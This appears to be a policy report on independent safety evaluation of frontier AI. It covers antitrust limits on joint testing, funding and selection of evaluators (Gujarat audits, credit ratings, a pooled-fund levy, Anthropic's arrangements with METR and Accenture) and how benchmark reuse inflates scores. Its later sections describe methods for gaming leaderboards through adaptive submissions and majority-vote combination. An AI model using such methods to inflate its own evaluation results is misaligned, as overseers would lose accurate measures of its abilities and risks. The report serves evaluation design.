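Some developers say they are cautious because agreements between rivals can break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

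Joint testing would probably pass antitrust review. Felstead finds it unlikely that testing each other's models or sharing incident reports would raise serious concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives further protection. It requires courts to judge contracts for qualifying research and testing under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act doesn't cover agreements on marketing or dividing markets, or exchanges of price information that the research doesn't need.

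The legal risk grows when one company's test result obliges others to act. In one proposal that Felstead discusses, all developers use the same auditor, and if one developer's model fails, the others also have to pause some of their work. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output. Developers can avoid much of the problem by sharing the test but letting each company decide alone how to respond to its result.

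Much of the recent dispute concerns agreements to slow development. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the three companies had been in talks for several weeks by mid-September. Later that month, a lawsuit accused them and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort in Congress to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption. The companies have asked for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley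 and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

A common test doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts on a panel opposed an exemption even for slowing the release of new capabilities, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. That warning applies to a members-only test if customers or regulators come to expect a passing score, because the members could then shut a new competitor out of the market. Open membership at a fair price would reduce this risk.

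Another expert on the panel doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition. Developers defending a shared test would therefore do better to argue that it makes testing cheaper and more accurate, rather than that safety excuses a restriction on competition.

Some uncertainty remains because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on new ones when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts, in *The Prompt* (2026), what the guidelines should include. Meanwhile, a group of developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which indicates how it would respond to a specific plan, though private parties could still sue. An independent administrator also helps, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, and could keep release dates and product plans from competitors.

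### Is safety testing a global public good?

Blomquist and colleagues examine the idea that AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate. Every country benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, including countries that didn't help pay for it, so companies and governments are likely to do too little to improve safety.

This is a good description of safety as an outcome, but it fits testing less well. A published harness is open to everyone, but developers can restrict access to other parts, such as test items on a private server, and evaluators can choose who gets their time. The claim therefore gives the public reason to care how much testing takes place, but it doesn't follow that governments must pay for every test or that every test should be open to all. Developers can pay for much of the work through a club.

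If a testing club excludes a small developer, an accident caused by that developer's untested model could still harm the club's members, a risk that an ordinary club wouldn't face. Members may therefore benefit from letting the developer in free. If the five members also paid its $0.3 million adaptation cost, each would spend another $60,000 and still save $140,000 compared with in-house testing.

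Blomquist and colleagues also point out that sharing safety work can spread dangerous capabilities. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone build one. The club could run such a test on its own server and give the small developer the result without the test items.

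## Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

Developers that agree to fund outside testing still have to decide who chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has a reason to please that developer, and one with its own funding may still need the developer's permission to access a model. Paying the evaluator, choosing it and granting it access are separate powers, so taking one away from the developer may leave it with the other two.

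### Where the money comes from now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It identifies the organisation behind each evaluation and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

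The count treats a short question set and a month-long investigation as one evaluation each, so it doesn't show how much outsiders contribute to a release decision. It also covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

Philanthropic funding can grow quickly, as it has at METR. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about seven times the stated minimum size of the AI Safety Fund. The commitments may be payable over several years, so this is not an annual budget. METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free access to their models.

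Other evaluators rely heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, lists in *Funders* about $26.1 million in 2026 grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October. Epoch AI has also taken money from OpenAI for its FrontierMath benchmark. Stan reports that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money depends on two AI companies listing their shares. Evaluators could therefore lose their funding because of a fall in AI share prices, for reasons unrelated to their work.

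### Six ways to pay

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Main temptation | Stability of the money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Be lenient to win the next contract | Good while the client is satisfied | Anthropic and Accenture |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers choose whom to admit | Follow donors' interests and avoid losing access | Varies with the fortunes of a few donors | METR |
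| Government budget | A public agency, which may use its own staff | Follow the government's priorities | Changes with politics | The AI Security Institute |
| Pooled fund | A separate administrator | Do only what the contract requires | Good if the law makes developers pay | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
| User subscription | Subscribers | Test what subscribers care about and keep the results from others | Rises and falls with sales | Some credit-rating agencies |
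| Insurer | The insurer | Ignore harm beyond the limit of the policy | Needs steady demand for cover | Possible in AI liability insurance |

The developer-pays model at least puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, defend that principle on the grounds that companies know more about their own risky activities than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding them. They object to letting the company choose its evaluator. That choice can distort the results even if nobody lies, because some evaluators use milder methods than others, and a developer that can compare them first may hire the mildest.

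An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't depend on a paid contract with the developer, but the developer still controls access. METR, for example, takes no cash from Anthropic but works there by invitation. Donors also influence which risks get attention by funding people who share their concerns. Government funding has a similar weakness, since ministers may care more about cyberattacks than about chatbots' effects on children, or may not want to embarrass a company they hope will invest in the country.

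Subscriptions would suit a group of banks or hospitals that wanted to know which AI model to buy. They suit public safety less well, because an evaluator funded by subscriptions has to keep its findings from people who don't pay, and a model that helps someone make a weapon endangers those people too. Subscribers also can't give the evaluator access to an unreleased model.

Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Kalkar and colleagues expect insurers to use evaluators' findings when they write liability cover for AI. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and an accident could do $10 billion of damage. An evaluation that made the accident less likely would be worth 100 times as much to society as to the insurer. Insurers could therefore pay for good tests of common,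 moderate failures and still neglect the worst ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays the evaluator and who chooses it comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator.

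The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

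All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly put half of the plants in each region under a new arrangement with four parts:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
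4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the backchecks showed that their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a failure. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

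Pollution also fell. The researchers surveyed emissions at all the plants about six months after the last audit visits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, so they had the most to lose once its information improved.

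The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Anyone who copied only the central payment would be adopting a reform that the experiment never tested alone. In 2015 Gujarat adopted the audit reforms across the state. Software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can decide who audits a particular plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

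### How much of this applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured something that another team could measure again. An administrator could likewise check an AI evaluator's scores by having someone else re-run part of the test on the same version of the model. A conclusion that a model poses little risk is much harder to check. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions.

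Random assignment also needs several interchangeable evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described the field as a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. An administrator that needed a biology evaluator might have only one good candidate. Random assignment would then achieve nothing, although the administrator could still stop the developer from picking a worse evaluator.

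The small number of assessments also weakens backchecks. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants would have faced an 89% chance of at least one backcheck, assuming the checks were independent. An AI evaluator that assessed two developers a year would face a 36% chance at the same backcheck rate. To restore the 89% chance, the administrator would have to re-check about two-thirds of the evaluator's assessments. This is expensive, but it may be affordable because there are so few assessments.

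Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Better information led to less pollution partly because plants expected the regulator to act on it. A pooled fund for AI could make reports more accurate without changing any developer's behaviour if nobody had the power or will to act on them.

The same people reported differently when somebody else chose, paid and checked them, and that finding applies to AI evaluators too. The 29% false-report rate shouldn't be applied to them, because it comes from a market where the fee often didn't cover the work, and no similar market exists for AI evaluators.

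### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Credit rating is closer to AI evaluation in one way, because a few specialised firms judge risks that may not materialise for years. The company or bank that issues a security usually pays for its rating, an arrangement called issuer pays. Kalkar and colleagues explain that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

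More competition can make this problem worse. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro showed in a theoretical model, *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), that a second agency lets issuers shop around for a better rating. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn looked for the effect in practice in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) by studying the rise of Fitch, the third-largest agency. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave more favourable ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

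Competition from an agency with different customers seems to have improved credit ratings. Han Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that suggest business interests influence ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them.

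These studies are observational, so other differences between companies or agencies could explain part of the results. Two features of AI evaluation also limit the comparison. An AI evaluator usually reports detailed findings rather than a single grade that the developer needs to sell its product, so developers gain less from shopping around. However, a lenient evaluation of the risk of a rare catastrophe could go undetected for many years, whereas bad credit ratings are eventually exposed when borrowers default, so an AI evaluator would have less reason to fear for its reputation.

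The studies suggest caution about having several AI evaluators compete for a developer's business, because each additional evaluator gives a developer that chooses its own another chance to find a lenient one. Having more evaluators is an advantage if someone other than the developer makes the choice.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published a proposal under which developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets specified requirements. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from developers, assign an evaluator to each job and pay it. Neither developers nor evaluators would have any role in governing the administrator.

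The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The first, for core verification, would pay for planned assessments, the largest part of the administrator's regular work. The second, a protected reserve, would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. The third would fund grants for reusable methods, training and new evaluators, so it could support the common tests that developers are slow to fund voluntarily. The other two would cover public reporting and administration.

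Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. An allocation committee would reject bids that fell short on method, expertise or security, then compare the prices of the rest. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but couldn't name a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, without needing to see the findings. Evaluators would not earn more for reporting a favourable result or a long list of failures.

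In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues instead want reviews of an evaluator's past work to affect its chances of getting more. That is sensible when nobody can measure accuracy directly, but it makes the quality of those reviews very important, because evaluators will produce tidy paperwork if that is mostly what reviewers reward.

Two American laws make industries pay for their own scrutiny. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Companies and brokers must pay the board a support fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials.

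The American accounting board and drug fees are better precedents for collecting money than for assigning private evaluators. The board inspects auditors, but public companies still hire and pay their own, and drug fees fund a government agency that does the review itself. Gujarat is the better model for assignment, and the strongest design would combine its random assignment and backchecks with American fee collection.

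Developers could set up a weaker version without a law. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so it has a reason to care what Meta will think of it when the money runs low. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and keeps its funders away from the committees that evaluate projects. Developers could easily copy that separation in a voluntary AI fund.

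The main obstacle to the full proposal is that the oversight body and the administrator don't exist. Legislators would have to create them and compel developers to pay. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could apply for the fund's money. This is a reason to look closely at the grant account, where the rules about who benefits are loosest, but it doesn't count against separating who pays the evaluator from who chooses it.

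### The dispute over Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. On September 18 it named Accenture as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

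Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying because neither exists yet. She also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is therefore both a customer of the company it will assess and a contractor paid by it.

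Anthropic pays METR no cash under the arrangement it announced in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff can publish their conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, adds that the company can still require the removal of certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

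The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR and Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
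- Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions limited in time and purpose.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

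Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. METR might meet it, but may not fully meet the fourth because it receives free model access. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for its main research tool is not fully protected from retaliation, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw access. The letter's signatories also have an interest in the outcome, since some of their organisations do embedded work and compete with firms such as Accenture.

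Critics think the non-profits are too close to the companies as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank supervisor, it has no legal power to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

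Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a donor with ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total, a significant share but too small to give one donor control.

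Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. People who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that judged the oil companies' safety. His argument is about structure and public trust, and he doesn't try to show that any particular finding was biased.

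METR refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, once described a less strict policy, under which METR would accept some donations from individual employees. She acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

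METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that METR doesn't simply approve whatever its host writes. But the review did not require Anthropic to give up a product, so it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

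In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues instead that companies should make the evidence itself public. She considers talk of "auditing" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If outsiders could examine the evidence, they would have less need to trust the evaluator. Publishing the evidence would help with the critics' concern about social ties, but it conflicts with the redactions that Anthropic requires.

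The critics' most practical point is that the developer chooses its own evaluator. Even if METR refused all free tokens and cut every tie to Coefficient Giving, Anthropic would still decide whether to invite it back. A developer that wanted to answer this criticism could let an outside body choose one of its evaluators and commit in advance to keeping that evaluator for a fixed term. It could also ask an evaluator with different funders, such as a government institute, to re-check a random part of METR's work. Agreement between the two would be better evidence of independence than any account of personal connections.

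### A worked levy for a pooled fund

The budget below is for a pooled fund that pays for three assessment teams, one each for loss of control, biological misuse and cyber misuse. It assumes that each team costs about $5 million, the amount METR (2025) sought for each of its main areas of work in 2026, including regular assessments across several companies of the risk of losing control of AI systems. Amounts without a source are illustrative.

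| Account | What it buys in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Three teams at METR's figure of $5 million each | $15.0 million |
| Protected reserve | Re-checks worth 20% of the core work, plus AI usage for three investigations at the $0.4 million reported for the Hugging Face incident | $4.2 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | One shared test at the price in the earlier example | $2.5 million |
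| Public reporting | Assumed | $0.5 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assumed | $2.8 million |
| Total | | $25.0 million |

The simplest levy divides this total in proportion to capital spending. If T is the fund's budget, K is one developer's capital spending and ΣK is the spending of all contributors, then the developer pays

T × K / ΣK.

Suppose five developers have capital spending of $19 billion, $41 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion, which spans the range that Koivula and Tlaie give for top AI companies. Raising $25 million from their combined $300 billion takes a levy of about 0.0083%. The smallest developer then pays $1.6 million and the largest $8.3 million. An equal split would charge each developer $5.0 million, about three times what the smallest pays under the levy. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a rate of 0.05%, about six times as high, which would raise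 $150 million.

METR's more recent fundraising suggests that the $5 million figure may be too low for deep, embedded assessments. If each team cost three times as much, the core work would cost $45 million and the reserve $10.2 million, raising the total to $61 million and the levy to about 0.02% of capital spending. Companies of this size are likely to have more trouble finding enough qualified evaluators than paying for them.

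Capital spending is a rough guide to how much evaluation a developer needs. A smaller company could release risky models often and pay very little. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also considering workload, with higher fees for more complex assessments. If half of the $25 million followed capital spending and half followed workload, and the smallest developer accounted for 30% of the work, it would pay about $4.5 million instead of $1.6 million. But a workload fee also gives developers a reason to hide changes to their models or describe them as minor. To limit this, the administrator could base each year's workload fee on the previous year's work and fund incident investigations only from the capital-spending fees, so that reporting a problem never raises a developer's bill.

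The fund would also be fragile if payment were voluntary. If the largest developer left and the budget stayed the same, every remaining contributor would pay 50% more. A legal duty to pay would prevent this. Until then, developers could promise several years' payments in advance and put them in a trust. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so an eighth of it would cover the fund's whole $25 million budget.

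## How reuse wears out a shared test

The people who run a pooled fund that pays for a shared test also have to know when to replace the test. Scores on a popular test usually rise over time, which can happen because models have improved or because the test has stopped measuring what its builders intended.

### Four reasons scores rise

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates its ability. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on text and code from the web, where people post and discuss published tests.

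Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers use earlier scores on a test to choose or tune their models. A developer that tries 20 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one is partly selecting for luck. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores carry information about the items.

A developer may also train a model on the skill or behaviour that a test measures. If a model does badly on a coding test, for example, the developer can train it on more problems of the same kind. The model may really get better at those problems, but its score can rise by more than its general coding ability does.

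A test is saturated when most models score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This happens because models improve, not because the test is reused, so a new test of the same difficulty would be just as saturated on its first day.

Testers can tell some of these causes apart by writing fresh items in the same way as the old ones.

| Cause | Effect on the score | Do fresh items show the same rise? |
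|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Overstates ability | No |
| Adaptive overfitting | Moves it in the direction the developer wants | No |
| Training on the tested skill | Rises partly or wholly because the model improved | Yes, if the model learned the skill and not just the items |
| Saturation | Accurate, but too close to other models' scores to be useful | Yes |

### How much luck adds to a score

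A test is a sample from all the items its builders could have written. A model's true score is the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items, and its measured score differs from this by chance. Suppose developers submit k models to a test with n items, having chosen all the models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard bound for this case. The chance that at least one measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

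2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 500 items, the bound is 6.1 percentage points for one submission and 10.3 points for 1,000. For a million submissions it is still only 13.2 points. The error grows in proportion to √(log k / n), so extra submissions add little as long as nobody uses the scores to choose them.

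Sharing a test therefore adds little error of this kind. If five developers each submit 1,000 models chosen in advance, the bound rises from 10.3 to 11.0 points. An in-house test that one developer runs on hundreds of checkpoints has nearly the same problem.

The bound covers unlucky cases, but selection also inflates scores in ordinary ones. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score. If their errors are independent, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high. With 500 items and a true score between 50% and 70%, one standard error is 2.0 to 2.2 points, so the published score will average 4 to 5 points too high. On a suite of 95 tasks, the size of the AI Security Institute's set of shorter cyber challenges, the same selection could add about 10 points.

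### When each submission depends on earlier scores

The bound above no longer holds once a developer uses one score to decide what to submit next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the model then depends on the particular items in the test, so its score is no longer a fair measure of its ability. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n), much faster than under the earlier bound.

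Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe a simple way to produce an error of this size. Someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret. They submit 1,000 random sets of answers and keep those that score above 50%, which average about 51.8% by luck. They then answer each question by majority vote among the sets they kept. The vote combines hundreds of small advantages, so the final answers score about 79% on this test, but the same method would score about 50% on 500 new questions. The error is 29 points, compared with a bound of 10.3 points for 1,000 submissions chosen in advance.

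Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what developers can learn from each submission. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. With a margin of 2 points, the best score can improve at most 50 times, however many models people submit, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the items. With k submissions and n test items, the worst-case error is roughly proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). It depends on log k, as it does when developers choose every model in advance.

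Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder with random answers scored against 4,000 secret labels. The ordinary leaderboard showed rapid false progress, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, and the rankings barely changed. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test is small. Many agent tests have a few hundred tasks or fewer, so their organisers shouldn't rely on the Ladder alone.

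Dwork and colleagues propose a related method for developers that have their own practice data. The organiser compares a model's results on the practice data and the secret items. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer gets a figure with random noise added. This lets developers check many models, as long as most of them have not overfitted.

### Why older tests held up

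If the worst case were common, popular benchmarks would have quickly become useless. Researchers tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that many people had used for years. Hardt and Recht explain that every model scored lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt newer models most, because they had benefited from more years of published scores, but on CIFAR-10 the more accurate models lost less. The drop across all models seems to come from small differences between the old and new images.

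Results for handwritten digits were similar. The usual test set for the well-known MNIST benchmark omits 50,000 digits from the original collection. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers found no overfitting when they tested models on these "lost digits".

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, offers another check. Contestants see public scores while they work, but Kaggle decides the final ranking on separate, private items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together, with some exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one, a contest to analyse data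 on the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in which the team that led on public scores finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Blum and Hardt suggest that most people avoid this trap because they respond only to clear improvements over the previous best. This is an informal version of the Ladder's rule, which ignores small changes.

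Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would have matched on 62%. This similarity leaves less room for luck when someone chooses the best of many models. If the 27 variants in the earlier example were as alike as these image models, the gain from publishing only the best would fall by about a third.

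Their large size also helped vision benchmarks withstand reuse. Mania and colleagues base their calculations on 50,000 ImageNet images, a hundred times as many items as a 500-item test has, which makes chance errors about ten times smaller. The good record of vision benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that a small safety test would hold up as well.

### Why scoring on many criteria is riskier

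The Ladder works because a leaderboard with one ranking has only one best score to beat. Many modern tests report a separate score for each task or type of harm, so that users can decide which ones matter. Allouah and Duchi show that reporting separate scores can remove the Ladder's protection.

Suppose a safety test scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. Model A gets 90 and 50, and model B gets 95 and 40. With equal weights, A averages 70 and B averages 67.5, so a Ladder that tracks only the average would reveal nothing new about B. But a user who gives refusals 80% of the weight would score A at 82 and B at 84. To serve that user, the leaderboard has to reveal B's result. With each added criterion, there are more ways for a model to be the best, so the leaderboard publishes results for more submissions and developers learn more about the test items.

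Allouah and Duchi prove that the cost of this rises sharply. They ask how many items a test needs, in the worst case, to report the best score accurately for any weighting of its criteria after k submissions:

- If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed grows with log k, as it does for a single ranking.
- If the number of criteria is at least some constant times log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, as fast as if the leaderboard had to give an accurate score for every submission.

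Between these two cases, the extra cost grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They call the change a phase transition. When the number of submissions, k, rises from 1,000 to a million, log k only doubles, but √k grows about 32-fold. An organiser that publishes exact scores could do even worse, because n must grow in proportion to k to keep √(k/n) constant.

Publishing less doesn't necessarily help, because the √k factor remains even if the organiser gives no scores and names only a model that is close to the best for each weighting. The theorem describes how fast the requirement grows, but its constants are unknown, so a test builder can't use it to work out how many items or criteria are safe.

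Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two good models with different strengths and made thousands of random rules for deciding which of the two answered each prompt. They submitted each rule as if it were a new model, kept the ones that did well, and combined those by majority vote into a final one.

The researchers ran the attack with two kinds of feedback. Under one-score feedback, the attacker saw a result only when the overall average set a new record. Under per-criterion feedback, the attacker saw a combination's separate scores unless an earlier combination had done at least as well on every criterion and better on one. They repeated each attack 250 times, each time splitting the items differently into a reused set and a fresh set.

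In the table, the score error is the gap between the best published score and the best score on the fresh items. One trial in ten had an error at least as large as the value listed. A false winner is a final combination that beat all the genuine models on the reused items but not on the fresh ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score error in points, per-criterion / one-score | False winners, per-criterion / one-score |
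|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |

On average, 95% of the attacks with per-criterion feedback produced a false winner, compared with 49% of those with one-score feedback. None of the final combinations ranked first on the fresh items. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between the two rates. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw results for about 1,018 random combinations under per-criterion feedback and about two under one-score feedback.

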